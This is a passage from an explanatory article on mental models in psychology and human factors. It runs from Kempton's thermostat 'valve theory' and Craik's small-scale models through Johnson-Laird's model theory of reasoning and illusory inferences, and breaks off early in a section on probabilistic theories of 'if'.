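# Mental models: how people reason, and how they understand and use automated systems

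## What a mental model is

A household thermostat is a switch that turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the dial setting and off when the room reaches it. Most furnaces run at a single speed, so a house at 60°F takes just as long to reach 68°F with the dial at 85 as with the dial at 68. Many people still turn the dial far past the temperature they want because they expect the house to warm up faster. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) traced this habit to a mistaken picture of the thermostat as a valve that releases more heat the further they turn it.

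A picture of this kind is called a *mental model*. It is a person's internal representation of a situation or system, which they use to explain it and predict what it will do. Psychologists took up the idea to explain how people reason, and engineers and designers used it to study how people operate machines and why they make mistakes. Researchers have since applied it to teams and to people's beliefs about AI systems. Much of their work is about whether a more accurate model makes a person better at the task, and the thermostat example suggests that the answer is not simple.

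Kempton, an anthropologist, interviewed Michigan residents about their heating. A well-educated man in his thirties gave the fullest account of the valve theory, comparing the dial to a gas pedal. Of the 12 people whom Kempton questioned closely about thermostats, two gave the whole valve theory and at least three more gave part of it. In a separate study, 62% of the residents interviewed from 38 houses in Wales expected a cold house to warm up faster with the thermostat turned all the way up. From these results and a survey of 43 college students, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans use at least part of the valve theory. The estimate is rough because there was no national survey.

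Kempton had less evidence linking theory to behaviour. Researchers at Princeton University had recorded thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey houses, and in one house someone moved the dial almost every waking hour. A person who thinks the thermostat works like a valve would do this to keep balancing the heat coming in against the heat leaking out. But Kempton had no interviews with that household, and he acknowledged that a disagreement over the right temperature could produce the same record.

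The wrong model works well for the people who hold it. They turn the heat up in colder weather, which is the right thing to do in many houses because the outlying rooms cool off, though people who understand the thermostat as a switch see no reason to do so. Those who hold the valve theory also expect a higher setting to burn more fuel, and it does, because a warmer house loses more heat through its shell. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who understood the switch, argued that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, since the furnace would have to reheat everything afterwards. He was wrong because, although his model of the thermostat was more accurate, he lacked a model of heat loss to go with it. But the valve theory does lead people to fiddle needlessly with the dial and to waste fuel when they forget to turn it back down.

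### Craik's small-scale model

The idea of a mental model goes back to the Cambridge psychologist and philosopher Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) started from the power of thought to predict events and divided prediction into three steps. A person first translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, then reasons from these to other symbols. Finally, the person translates the new symbols back into the world, for example by building a bridge to the design or recognising that an event has turned out as expected. The result resembles what the real process would have produced, but the person can reach it without building a bridge and sending a train across to see if it holds.

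The thermostat illustrates these steps. Suppose a furnace warms a house by 4 degrees an hour, and the owner comes home to find it at 60°F and wants it at 68. An owner with the switch model treats the setting as a stopping point, works out that the house will take two hours to reach 68 at any setting of 68 or above, and leaves the dial at 68. An owner with the valve model treats the setting as a rate, works out that 85 gives more heat per hour than 68, and turns the dial up. Both owners reason soundly from the same facts, but they reach different predictions because their models connect the parts in different ways.

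Craik defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. He meant literally that the model works in the same way as the process, in the respects that matter at the time. It need not look like the original. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds together oscillations of different frequencies and so reproduces the rise and fall of the water at a given place. Shipbuilders tested a model of the liner *Queen Mary* in a tank because a model is cheaper and easier to handle than a ship. Craik proposed that the nervous system offers a similar advantage. An organism that has a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives, pick the best and react to a situation before it arises.

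In Craik's view, brains have an advantage over tanks and pulleys because they do not have to produce an object. If someone tries to extend the series of whole numbers by piling up bricks, the pile will fall over or the bricks will run out. A nervous system only has to combine patterns of excitation, so it can imitate a far wider range of processes. Craik also saw that any model must break down somewhere, because it is an analogy and differs from the thing it imitates. The valve theory, for example, breaks down when it is used to predict how fast a house warms up.

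Craik presented all this as a hypothesis. He called the evidence from anatomy and electrophysiology "scanty", and hoped mainly to state the idea clearly enough that others could find where it failed. He died at 31, before he could develop it in any detail (Williams, 2017).

### Two books with one title

Engineers who studied how people steer vehicles and control machinery were using the notion of an internal model by the 1960s. Psychologists adopted it later. According to *What are mental models?*, a page from researchers who work on Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of reasoning, cognitive scientists assumed that people reason by the laws of symbolic logic until Johnson-Laird published his book *Mental Models* in 1983. That same year, Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens published a collection of chapters by various researchers under the same title. The two groups were aware of each other, since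 Gentner and Johnson-Laird had both given papers at a symposium on mental models in 1981, but they used the term to study different questions.

Johnson-Laird, a British psychologist, wanted to know how people draw conclusions at all. Told that the spoon is to the left of the knife and the plate is to the right of the knife, most people can say at once that the spoon is to the left of the plate. On Johnson-Laird's account they do this by building a small layout in the mind and reading the answer off it, with no rule of logic involved. They build the layout for the occasion, and it can go as soon as they have the answer. (His full theory adds that each model stands for one possibility, mirrors the structure of what it represents and leaves out what is false.)

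Gentner and Stevens worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Massachusetts, and their book grew out of a 1980 workshop that the US Office of Naval Research helped pay for. The Navy's interest was practical. Two colleagues at the company, Smith and Collins (1983), explained in *Applied Cognitive Science* that Americans increasingly had to design, operate and repair complex systems, and that operating or repairing one requires a model of how it behaves. So the book's chapters deal with what people know, rightly or wrongly, about particular things: electric circuits, pocket calculators, falling objects, heat, and the navigation of Micronesian sailors. Anderson, Howe and Tolmie draw much the same contrast between the relatively general treatment in Johnson-Laird's book and the specific examples in the collection.

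In both senses, a mental model is a representation structured like the thing it represents, and a person gets an answer by working on it. A flawed model in either sense produces consistent mistakes, from which researchers can infer the model. The two senses differ in how long the model lasts and what it contains. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, describes Johnson-Laird's models as temporary sketches in working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. She says her own tradition concerns lasting knowledge of a domain, and she faults Johnson-Laird's for paying little attention to such knowledge or to causes.

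One of Gentner's examples shows how lasting and temporary mental models might work together. When a glass of water tips over, people can quickly picture the water's path across the table and judge whether it will reach the floor. They draw on lasting knowledge of how liquids spread, but their model of this particular spill is new and soon forgotten. Gentner cites evidence that lasting causal models influence the temporary ones people build under time pressure. She also reports that once people know a system well, they recall how it behaves instead of running a full simulation of it.

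### The system, the designer's model and the user's model

In the opening chapter of the Gentner and Stevens collection, Donald Norman argued that anyone who studies mental models has to keep four things apart. The *target system*, t, is the thing itself. The *conceptual model*, C(t), is an accurate, consistent and complete account of the system that designers, teachers or scientists devise. The user's *mental model*, M(t), grows out of use and is what guides the user. The fourth, C(M(t)), is the scientist's account of what the user believes, which may itself be mistaken. With a home heating system, t is the thermostat and furnace, C(t) is the engineer's account of the switch, M(t) is whatever Bill has in his head, and C(M(t)) is Kempton's "valve theory".

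Norman watched people use calculators, text editors, cameras and other devices, and concluded that they understood them poorly. Their mental models were incomplete, and they had little ability to run them in their heads. The models were unstable, because people forgot the details of systems they had not used for a while. They also lacked firm boundaries, so people confused similar devices. People kept up habits they themselves called superstitious, and took extra physical steps to save some thinking.

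Most of the examples came from the calculator users. Norman had them think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems, then questioned them about the machine. One type of calculator needed two presses of the clear key to empty all its registers (the places where it stores numbers). But people also pressed the key several times on the other types, which did not need clearing before a new problem. In the middle of a problem, however, one person hesitated to press it even once, for fear of erasing too much.

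Norman did not think the extra presses were foolish. A rule of always pressing clear several times works on every calculator, so the user doesn't have to remember what each one needs. Users' models, he wrote, "need not be technically accurate (and usually are not), but they must be functional." His evidence came from watching and questioning people, so it gives little indication of how common each flaw is or how much harm it does, but it supports the same conclusion as Kempton's interviews.

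### A definition by purpose

By the mid-1980s the term "mental model" was widely used but seldom defined. In their review *On Looking into the Black Box*, the engineers Rouse and Morris (1985; published in a journal in 1986) found "surprisingly few explicit definitions" of it. Some of these definitions covered everything a person needs to know to control a machine. Rouse and Morris warned that research using such a broad definition would conclude only that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks."

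Rouse and Morris defined mental models by what people use them for. In their definition, mental models are the mechanisms with which people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it functions and what state it is in, and predict its future states. A person with a model of a thermostat can describe it as a device with a dial on the wall that keeps the room at a chosen temperature (purpose and form), explain that it switches the furnace on and off and has it on now (function and state), and predict that the furnace will stop within the hour. Rouse and Morris acknowledged that this did not fully separate mental models from knowledge in general, and they wondered whether the concept had more than marginal value. The definition does at least identify particular kinds of knowledge and their uses.

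A second difficulty was that nobody can observe a mental model directly. Rouse and Morris discuss an experiment by Kessel and Wickens, who trained some people to control a system by hand and others to monitor an automatic controller, and then had everyone monitor. Those trained by hand did better, and the experimenters inferred that the two groups had built different models. Rouse and Morris accepted the result as evidence of an effect, but pointed out that performance also depends on what people perceive and how they carry out a response. They were more critical of researchers who assume a model, adjust it until its output matches human performance, and then claim that it is the model people actually have.

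Asking people about their mental models can temporarily change those models. Seven months after his interview, Bill told Kempton that the questions had momentarily forced the switch theory on him, and that he had then forgotten it and probably gone back to his old ways.

Researchers still had no agreed definition in 1998, when Doyle and Ford's *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research* reviewed the literature of a field that builds computer simulations of organisations and economies. One writer in the field called mental models deeply ingrained, while another thought they could change during a single conversation. Some writers considered them extremely simple, and others said they were not simple at all. Doyle and Ford concluded that researchers should use the term more narrowly.

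### Kinds of model, and what people do with them

A *functional model* is knowledge of what a system does and how to use it, such as which keys to press on a calculator to divide 6 by the sum of 3 and 5. A *structural model* is knowledge of how the system works inside, such as that the calculator keeps its numbers in four registers, and what each key does to each register. Smith and Collins take this contrast from the psychologist Richard Young, who argued that people normally get by with functional models. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* (1987), a report for the US National Research Council, reserves the name "mental model" for structural models, on the grounds that only a user who knows how a system works can explain its responses and work out what to do in a new situation. So two authors may disagree about whether mental models help people simply because one counts functional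 knowledge as a mental model and the other does not.

*Accuracy* is how closely a person's model matches the real system, or an expert's model of it. Gentner gives the example of operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, who took a high reading to mean that the reactor held too much coolant and drew coolant off when it had dangerously little. *Similarity* is how closely the models of two or more people match each other. For example, skilled programmers organise the vocabulary of a programming language more alike than novices do, according to the National Research Council report. As people become experts, their models tend to become both more accurate and more similar, so the two properties are easy to confuse. But people can also share an inaccurate model, as a couple do when they both believe in the valve theory of their thermostat.

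A mental model also affects whether a person is willing to use a system. *Trust* is a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain. One of Norman's calculator users had little trust in the memory key because she was afraid of wiping the memory by mistake. *Reliance* is what a person does, such as using a system or following its advice. She wrote her partial results on paper instead of storing them in the calculator. Without paper, she might well have used the memory key while trusting it no more than before. Her caution came as much from doubts about her own understanding as from any fault in the calculator. *Calibration* concerns whether such caution suits what the machine can really do.

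## Johnson-Laird's theory of reasoning, 1975 to 2010

Johnson-Laird developed his theory as an alternative to the older idea that people have a logic in their heads. Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, wrote that "reasoning is nothing more than the propositional calculus itself", the part of logic that deals with "and", "or", "if" and "not" (quoted in Johnson-Laird and Khemlani, 2014, *Toward a Unified Theory of Reasoning*). Martin Braine, Lance Rips and other psychologists turned this idea into theories of *mental logic*, in which people reason by unconsciously applying formal rules.

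Johnson-Laird started out close to this view. He and Khemlani list a paper he wrote in 1975 among the early theories based on formal logic, but they also credit it with the first proposal that people reason from models of possibilities.

### Reasoning by rules

According to a rule theory, people make a deduction by first reducing the sentences to their logical form and then proving a conclusion from them. With the rule *modus ponens*, for example, a person can infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A", whatever A and B stand for. This would explain how people can reason about things they have no experience of.

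Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Mental models and human reasoning*, illustrates rule theories with an example. Someone believes that either the market will do better or else they can't retire, and then learns that they can retire. Rule theories have no rule for an exclusive "or", where exactly one of two statements is true. The reasoner therefore has to recast the first belief as "A or not-B, and not both", where A means that the market will do better and B means that the person can retire. Given B, the rules yield A. According to these theories, an inference should be harder the longer its proof, and Johnson-Laird accepts that some experiments have found this.

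His main doubt was about how people get to the logical form of a sentence. In Dickens's *David Copperfield*, Mr Micawber advises that a man with twenty pounds a year will be happy if he spends sixpence less than that and miserable if he spends sixpence more. To extract the logical form, a reader has to know that nineteen pounds, nineteen shillings and six pence, the sum Micawber gives, is less than twenty pounds, and that happiness excludes misery. Nobody has found a general procedure for doing this with everyday sentences. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2009), in *Disjunctive illusory inferences and how to eliminate them*, point out that users of Rips's computer program, which reasons by rules, have to supply the logical forms themselves. Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Against Logical Form*, adds that a mental logic would need infinitely many axioms to cover the relations that people reason about.

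Logic also allows too many conclusions. A conclusion is *valid* if it holds in every case in which the premises hold, so "I can retire" implies "I can retire and I can retire", and so on without end. Rule theorists design their rules to block such conclusions, but then have trouble explaining how people can tell that a silly conclusion is still valid. Johnson-Laird proposed that people look for conclusions that are new, brief and lose no information. Someone who knows that it is raining would not bother to conclude that it is raining or cold, or both, because that is less informative than what they already know.

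People also depart from standard logic when a valid conclusion turns out to be false. Suppose a friend goes to fetch the car and should be back in ten minutes, but twenty minutes go by. In standard logic, new information never cancels a valid conclusion, and anything follows from a contradiction. But people drop the conclusion and look for an explanation. In one study, participants read that a gun fires if someone pulls the trigger, and that someone pulled the trigger but the gun did not fire. They typically gave causes, such as that someone had emptied the gun, so it had no bullets. More than 500 of Italy's best high school graduates later rated explanations of this kind. Evidently drawn to good explanations, they ranked a cause together with its effect as more probable than either one alone, which is impossible.

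Luca Bonatti (1994), a defender of mental logic, replied in *Why should we abandon the mental logic hypothesis?* that these arguments were either inconclusive or just as much a problem for mental models. Micawber's advice shows why the reply has some force. If readers understand the advice by building one model of happiness and one of misery, a psychologist still has to explain how they get from the words to the models. Johnson-Laird's answer is that they use what they know, but a rule theorist could say the same about how they get from the words to logical form. Logicians have also devised systems in which new facts can cancel old conclusions. *Logical reasoning* argues more broadly that both sides had wrongly assumed that a mental logic must be a set of inference rules. So the difficulties count against a simple rule theory, but they do little to show that people use models. To show that,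 Johnson-Laird needed predictions on which the two theories differed.

### What a mental model contains

Johnson-Laird's theory, which psychologists often call the *model theory*, has three main assumptions. One is that each mental model represents a distinct possibility, capturing what is common to the different ways it could occur. For example, the statement that a triangle is to the right of a circle needs only one model, even though the shapes could be any size and any distance apart.

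The retirement problem is simple on this view. The first belief gives two models, one in which the market does better and one in which the person cannot retire. Learning that retirement is possible eliminates the second model, so the person concludes from the first that the market does better. Johnson-Laird and Savary (1996), in *Illusory Inferences about Probabilities*, extended the idea to degrees of certainty. A conclusion is necessary if it holds in all the models, probable if it holds in most of them, and possible if it holds in at least one.

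Johnson-Laird also assumed that models are *iconic* as far as they can be, meaning that their parts stand in the same relations as the parts of what they represent. This is close to Craik's idea of a shared relation-structure. Suppose a description puts A to the left of B and B to the left of C. It also places D in front of A, and E in front of C. Where is D in relation to E? A person can add each object to a layout in turn:

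```
A   B   C
D       E
```

The layout shows that D is to the left of E, although no premise mentions them together. Someone using rules would first have to prove that A is to the left of C from the premises that A is left of B and B is left of C. They would then need further rules about two dimensions to infer that D is to the left of E.

Putting E in front of B instead of in front of C makes the comparison a test of the two theories. The proof is shorter because a premise already gives the relation between A and B, but the person still needs to build only one layout. Rule theories therefore predict that the second problem is easier, while the model theory predicts no difference in difficulty. Experiments found no reliable difference.

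A description that fits two layouts is a stronger test. If A and C are both to the left of B, D is in front of C, and E is in front of B, then A could be on either side of C. D is to the left of E in both layouts, and the proof of this is short because a premise gives the relation between C and B. Johnson-Laird reports that people find problems with two layouts much harder, although the shorter proof would suggest that they are easier.

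A mental model need not be a visual image. People reason more slowly about relations that are easy to visualise ("dirtier than") than about spatial relations ("in front of") or abstract ones ("smarter than"). Brain scans showed extra activity in a visual area only for the easily visualised relations. Johnson-Laird attributes the delay to irrelevant detail in the images, which people have to process. Some ideas cannot be represented iconically. No layout can show that a triangle is *not* to the right of a circle, so Johnson-Laird and his colleagues added a symbol for "not" to the models.

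The last assumption, the *principle of truth*, is that mental models represent what is true in a possibility and leave out what is false. It applies in two ways to a statement such as "Either there is a circle on the board or else there isn't a ...", where just one part is true.

| | Mental models | Fully explicit models |
|---|---|---|
| First possibility | circle | circle, triangle |
| Second possibility | no triangle | no circle, no triangle |

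Neither column includes the boards that would make the statement false, such as one with a circle and no triangle. The mental models also leave out the part of the statement that is false in each possibility. In the first possibility, it is false that there isn't a triangle, so there must be one, but the mental model contains only the circle. A *fully explicit model* also represents what is false. The two fully explicit models make it easy to see that the board has a circle if and only if it has a triangle, which few people notice when they read the statement.

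Leaving out what is false saves space in working memory. *Illusory inferences* (Johnson-Laird and Savary, 1999) suggests that people do make mental "footnotes" about what is false, but forget them in all but the simplest problems.

The same economy could explain a well-known finding that some inferences from "if" are harder than others. In this account, people who are told that the printer won't work if the ink cartridge is empty represent an empty cartridge and a printer that won't work, and leave the other possibilities unspecified. When they learn that the cartridge is empty, they easily infer that the printer won't work. When they learn instead that the printer works, many say that nothing follows, although it follows that the cartridge isn't empty. Rule theories can also explain this, because the second inference needs a longer proof. But Johnson-Laird and Khemlani cite evidence that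 people do better on this type of problem when they learn the fact before the "if" sentence. That order doesn't shorten the proof, but it does mean that people already know the printer works and don't need to build the model in which it doesn't.

"If" was nevertheless a weak point. Bonatti (1994), in *Propositional reasoning by model*, charged that the theory seriously misrepresented conditional sentences, and Johnson-Laird acknowledged in 2010 that critics of his account of them remained unconvinced. (A later revision of the theory broke with standard logic altogether.)

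### More models, more mistakes

If people reason by building models, a problem that requires more models should take longer and produce more mistakes. The clearest demonstration uses pairs of statements containing "or". In one pair, the first statement is that Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, but not both, and the second is that Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia, but not both.

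If Raphael is in Tacoma, Julia cannot be in Atlanta, so by the second statement Paul must be in Philadelphia. If Julia is in Atlanta, Raphael cannot be in Tacoma and Paul cannot be in Philadelphia. These are the only two possibilities, so either Raphael is in Tacoma and Paul is in Philadelphia, or else Julia is in Atlanta.

The problem becomes harder if each statement ends with "or both". Each statement then allows three possibilities, and the two together allow five. In four of them Julia is in Atlanta, while Raphael may or may not be in Tacoma and Paul may or may not be in Philadelphia. In the fifth, Julia is not in Atlanta, so Raphael must be in Tacoma and Paul in Philadelphia.

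In Johnson-Laird's 2010 article, just over 20% of the general public's conclusions were correct for the exclusive pairs and under 5% for the inclusive pairs. Princeton students did much better, but their accuracy also fell, from about 75% to under 30%. Johnson-Laird and Khemlani give 25% and under 10% for the public, a similar drop.

Almost any theory would predict that the longer list is harder, so the mistakes are more informative than the percentages. Just under a third of all the public's responses described a single possibility, such as one particular arrangement of people and cities, that was consistent with the premises but did not follow from them. People seem to have settled for one model when the task was too hard for them. Johnson-Laird's general estimate is that people have trouble with more than three models.

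Diagrams helped the Princeton students only if they showed the possibilities. In a preliminary study reported in *How Diagrams Can Improve Reasoning* (Bauer and Johnson-Laird, 1993), the diagrams used icons only to mark whether an "or" was inclusive or exclusive, and the students did no better. The main experiment used diagrams that made the alternatives more explicit, some of them drawn as electrical circuits, and the students reasoned faster and more accurately.

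Johnson-Laird attributed some other mistakes to the limits of quick, intuitive thinking, which he believed could handle only one model and could not apply a premise repeatedly. Suppose Anne, Beth, Charles and Diana belong to a group in which everyone loves anyone who loves someone, and Anne loves Beth. Most people see that everyone loves Anne. When asked whether Charles loves Diana, most say no, because they have been thinking only about Anne and Beth. But if everyone loves Anne, then everyone loves someone, so by the same premise everyone loves everyone, and Charles loves Diana. Reaching this answer takes deliberate thought, because the reasoner has to apply the premise again to a conclusion drawn from it.

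Defenders of mental logic disputed both the results and what they meant. O'Brien, Braine and Yang (1994), in *Propositional reasoning by mental models?*, reported experiments in which people avoided fallacies that the model theory predicted and routinely made valid inferences that, according to that theory, should have needed too many models. Bonatti argued that Braine's rules could account for all the new findings worth considering.

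In their reply, *Why models rather than rules give a better account of propositional reasoning*, Johnson-Laird and colleagues (1994) noted that their critics disagreed with each other. O'Brien, Braine and Yang thought the theory was easy to refute, while Bonatti thought it was too flexible to refute. Johnson-Laird and colleagues also rejected the first charge. The two camps reported contradictory success rates for the same set of premises, so an outsider could not settle the matter by comparing the rates.

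Part of the difficulty is that people do not all solve a problem in the same way. In one experiment, participants with paper and pencil thought aloud about coloured marbles in a box. They read that there was a blue marble or a brown one but not both, a brown or a white one but not both, and a white one if and only if there was a red one. Did it follow that if there was a blue marble, there was a red one? Most often, participants drew a diagram with a row for each possibility:

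```
blue   white   red
brown
```

Other people turned the premises into a chain, which looks very much like a proof: if blue then not brown, if not brown then white, if white then red. Johnson-Laird maintains that problems needing more models were harder whichever strategy people used. But thinking aloud cannot reveal which mental processes underlie a strategy because, as Johnson-Laird and Savary observe, people can report which premise they are considering but not how they draw a particular conclusion from it.

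### Illusory inferences

The principle of truth gave Johnson-Laird a more distinctive prediction. If people leave out what is false, there should be problems on which nearly everyone makes the same mistake and feels sure of the answer. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird (2000), in *Illusions in modal reasoning*, studied problems like this one about a hand of cards. Only one of three statements is true:

- The hand has a king or an ace, or both.
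- The hand has a queen or an ace, or both.
- The hand has a jack or a ten, or both.

Could there be an ace in the hand? In the experiment, 95% of participants said yes. The correct answer is no.

The mental models of the first statement are a king, an ace, and a king with an ace. Two of the three contain an ace, and the same goes for the second statement, so an ace seems perfectly possible. But an ace would make both of those statements true, and only one statement can be. Fully explicit models avoid the mistake because they also take in what follows from the falsity of the other two statements:

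| The one true statement | Hands that make it true (its mental models) | Cards that the two false statements exclude | Hands that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| King or ace, or both | king; ace; king and ace | queen, ace, jack, ten | king |
| Queen or ace, or both | queen; ace; queen and ace | king, ace, jack, ten | queen |
| Jack or ten, or both | jack; ten; jack and ten | king, queen, ace | jack; ten; jack and ten |

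No ace remains in any row. Participants answered only 15% of such problems correctly, compared with 91% of control problems, which people can get right without thinking about what is false. The wording "only one is true" therefore cannot be the only cause of the errors.

Johnson-Laird found these illusions by accident. He was debugging a computer program of his theory and gave it roughly this problem: if there is a king in the hand then there is an ace, or else if there is a queen then there is an ace; and there is a king. Using mental models, the program concluded that there was an ace. Using fully explicit models, it found that conclusion invalid. Johnson-Laird thought the second result was obviously wrong and spent some time looking for the bug, until he worked through the problem by hand and found that the result was right. "Or else" means that one of the two "if" sentences is false.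 The first is false only if there is a king without an ace, and the second only if there is a queen without an ace, so in either case there is no ace.

The discovery also overturned part of Johnson-Laird's theory. He had held that people go wrong by overlooking some of the possibilities, so their mistaken conclusions would still be consistent with the premises. But here every hand that people explicitly picture contains an ace, which the premises rule out.

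Johnson-Laird and Savary gave 16 Princeton students two illusory problems of this kind and two similar control problems. Every student drew the predicted wrong conclusion on both illusions, while 88% answered one control correctly and 100% the other. The students were about as confident on the illusions (an average of 4.4 out of 5) as on the controls (4.3), so they do not seem to have been confused.

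Rips suggested that people who inferred an ace might have read "or else" as a programmer would, to mean "if there is a king then there is an ace, else if there is no king then there is an ace". That reading does make an ace certain. So Johnson-Laird and Savary removed the phrase and told visitors to a puzzle website that one of two clues was true and the other false. Of 20 visitors, 15 still inferred the ace. The visitors chose from three answers and could have guessed, but the result makes Rips's explanation less likely.

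Another experiment also avoided "if". Forty Princeton students read that only one of two statements was true: Albert or Betty is here, or both; and Charlie or Betty is here, or both. They also read that Albert and Charlie were not here. Most (85%) concluded that Betty was here, which would make both statements true. On a control problem with the same two statements, 98% were right. However, the illusory problem is flawed because its premises contradict each other, and in standard logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction, including the one the students drew. The problem with the king, queen and ace is better evidence, because its premises are consistent and it contains no "if".

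The illusions are hard for rule theories to explain, since valid rules lead only to valid conclusions. Bonatti and David O'Brien, one of Braine's collaborators, suggested that people suppose one of the statements is true, reason correctly from it and forget about the other. Johnson-Laird and Savary answered with a problem in which only one of two statements is true: some of the plastic beads are not red, or none of the plastic beads are red. Could it be that none of the red beads are plastic? Most people wrongly say yes, which Bonatti and O'Brien's account can explain because that answer follows from supposing the second statement. But people also say, correctly, that some of the red beads could be plastic. That conclusion does not follow from supposing either statement, so on Bonatti and O'Brien's account people should say no.

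One of Bonatti's objections in 1994 was that the procedures for building models either allowed invalid inferences or were of no use to psychology. But by 1996, Johnson-Laird was presenting invalid inferences as evidence for his theory.

Illusions can also make people reject something that is possible. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird studied problems such as one about a meal, in which only one of two statements is true. The first is that you have the bread, and the second is that you have the soup or the salad, but not both. When asked whether you could have all three, most people say no. The correct answer is yes, because if the first statement is true, the second must be false, and it is false if you have both the soup and the salad. A general tendency to say yes therefore cannot explain all the illusions.

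If people make these mistakes because they neglect falsity, drawing their attention to it should reduce the mistakes. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird reduced the illusions by telling people to check their conclusions against the condition that only one premise was true. Yang and Johnson-Laird (2000), in *How to eliminate illusions in quantified reasoning*, taught people to check each conclusion twice, first with one statement true and the other false, then the reverse. They did as well on the illusory problems as on the control problems. The principle of truth is therefore better understood as a habit that saves effort than as a fixed limit on what people can represent.

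The *suppositional theory* remains a rival explanation for the problems with "if". According to this theory, people judge an "if" sentence by supposing that its first part is true, and ignore the sentence when that part is false. Given a king, they ignore "if there is no king then there is an ace" and treat "if there is a king then there is an ace" as the one true statement, so an ace is the reasonable answer. Espino, Orenes and Moreno-Ríos (2024), in *Illusory inferences in conditional expressions*, tested this account by varying the wording. According to the model theory, "only if" brings two possibilities to mind from the start, so people should answer that there may or may not be an ace, and they did. The model theory predicts the usual illusion with "if and only if", but people chose "there is an ace" and "there may or may not be" about equally often. The "only if" result favours the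 model theory, though supporters of the suppositional theory had made no explicit prediction about that wording.

Illusions may do little harm in ordinary conversation. Johnson-Laird and Savary searched the web for the words "or else if" and found a professor's warning to students that either they would get a zero if their absence was not excused, or else if it was excused their other work would count. Read strictly, the warning means that one of these two rules is false. The professor should have written "and". But he and the students presumably had the same two possibilities in mind, so they would have understood each other, just as people with the valve theory of the thermostat manage to heat their homes.

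### Belief and counterexamples

In principle, people can correct a mistaken inference by finding a *counterexample*, a possibility in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Whether they look for one depends partly on what they already believe. In an experiment by Johnson-Laird, Jane Oakhill and Alan Garnham, participants read that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant were gourmets and that some of the gourmets drank wine. Most concluded that some of the Frenchmen drank wine. In another version, some of the gourmets were Italians, and very few people concluded that some of the Frenchmen were Italians.

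The two problems have the same logical form, and neither conclusion is valid. On Johnson-Laird's account, people start with much the same model for both, in which some of the French gourmets are also wine-drinkers or Italians. A panel of judges had rated the conclusion about wine as believable, and participants who reached it were satisfied and stopped. The conclusion about Italians struck the judges as preposterous, so participants who reached it went on looking until they found another model:

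```
Frenchman   gourmet
Frenchman   gourmet
Frenchman   gourmet
            gourmet   Italian
            gourmet   Italian
```

Here all the premises hold and no Frenchman is Italian, so participants answered that nothing follows. Rules that respond only to logical form do not easily explain this result. A defender of mental logic could say that people check their proofs more carefully when they dislike the conclusion. But this would not explain what people find when they check, since the existing rule theories make no use of counterexamples.

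People also use counterexamples when they judge other people's conclusions. In a study by Johnson-Laird and Uri Hasson, participants explained in writing why they rejected various inferences. Some conclusions contradicted the premises, such as "neither A nor B" drawn from "A or B, or both". Others were consistent with the premises but did not follow from them, such as "A and B". If people compare models, the contradictions should be easier to detect, because the conclusion has no model in common with the premises. Participants correctly rejected 92% of the contradictory conclusions and 74% of the consistent ones. They gave counterexamples for 51% of the consistent conclusions and 21% of the contradictory ones, where they tended to point out the contradiction instead. Participants who used counterexamples more were also more accurate. A group that wrote no explanations performed about the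 same, so writing them did not itself change performance.

People also use counterexamples to reason about "more than half". If more than half the people at a conference speak French and more than half speak English, it does not follow that more than half speak both. Among ten people, for example, six could speak French and six English, with only two speaking both. Participants spontaneously drew diagrams of such cases. The standard logic of "any" and "some" cannot express "more than half", and Johnson-Laird notes that the rule theories of the time could not deal with it.

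Finding a counterexample can take effort. Suppose that five students include at least three joggers, at least three writers and at least three dancers. Must one of them be all three? Most people first think of a group in which someone is all three. A counterexample is a group in which two students jog and write, two write and dance, and the fifth jogs and dances. In a brain-imaging study, only problems that required such a search activated an area at the front of the right hemisphere, while hard arithmetic with the same premises did not. Other imaging studies of reasoning found no activity there, possibly because their problems did not require counterexamples, and Johnson-Laird concedes that no coherent picture of reasoning in the brain has emerged.

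Outside the laboratory, people may have no reason to suspect that a counterexample exists. Johnson-Laird's example is the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, drowning many people on board. A member of the crew normally closed the doors before the ship put to sea, and in the crew's model someone had done so. They made the mistake because nothing prompted them to consider an alternative to this one plausible model, not because the logic was difficult. The case illustrates the theory but, unlike an experiment, does not test it.

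## The challenge from probability theories, from the 1990s

In most of the experiments described so far, people had to take the premises as true and say what followed. Outside the laboratory, people are seldom so sure of their premises. A driver who turns the key expects the car to start but knows that it might not. From 1994, the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that everyday reasoning usually starts from uncertain premises, so psychologists should judge it by the standards of probability rather than logic. David Over and Jonathan Evans developed a similar view, and its supporters came to call it the *new paradigm*. According to *Paradigms, Possibilities, and Probabilities* (Oaksford, Over and Cruz, 2018), the approach is attractive because more of what people infer counts as rational.

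### "If" as a conditional probability

In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true. "If you turn the key, the car starts" is therefore true whenever you leave the key alone. Logicians call this reading the *material conditional*. The new paradigm replaces it with the *probability conditional*, which has the probability of B given A:

P(if A then B) = P(B given A)

To judge the sentence, people suppose that someone turns the key and ask how likely the car is to start. If it starts on nine out of ten of the mornings when someone turns the key, the probability is 0.9. Mornings when nobody turns the key don't affect it.

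Probability theories also change the test of a good inference. An inference from one premise is *probabilistically valid* if the conclusion cannot be less probable than the premise, whatever consistent probabilities a person assigns. "This car is a black Citroën, so it is black" is valid in this sense, because every black Citroën is a black car.

Many inferences pass both this test and the logical one, but some with "if" do not. Logic allows a step from "if A then B" to "if A and C then B", whatever C may be. On the material reading, if the car starts whenever you turn the key, then it also starts whenever you turn the key with an empty tank. But consider the probabilities:

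- The chance that the car starts, given that you turn the key, is 0.9.
- The chance that it starts, given that you turn the key and the tank is empty, is 0.

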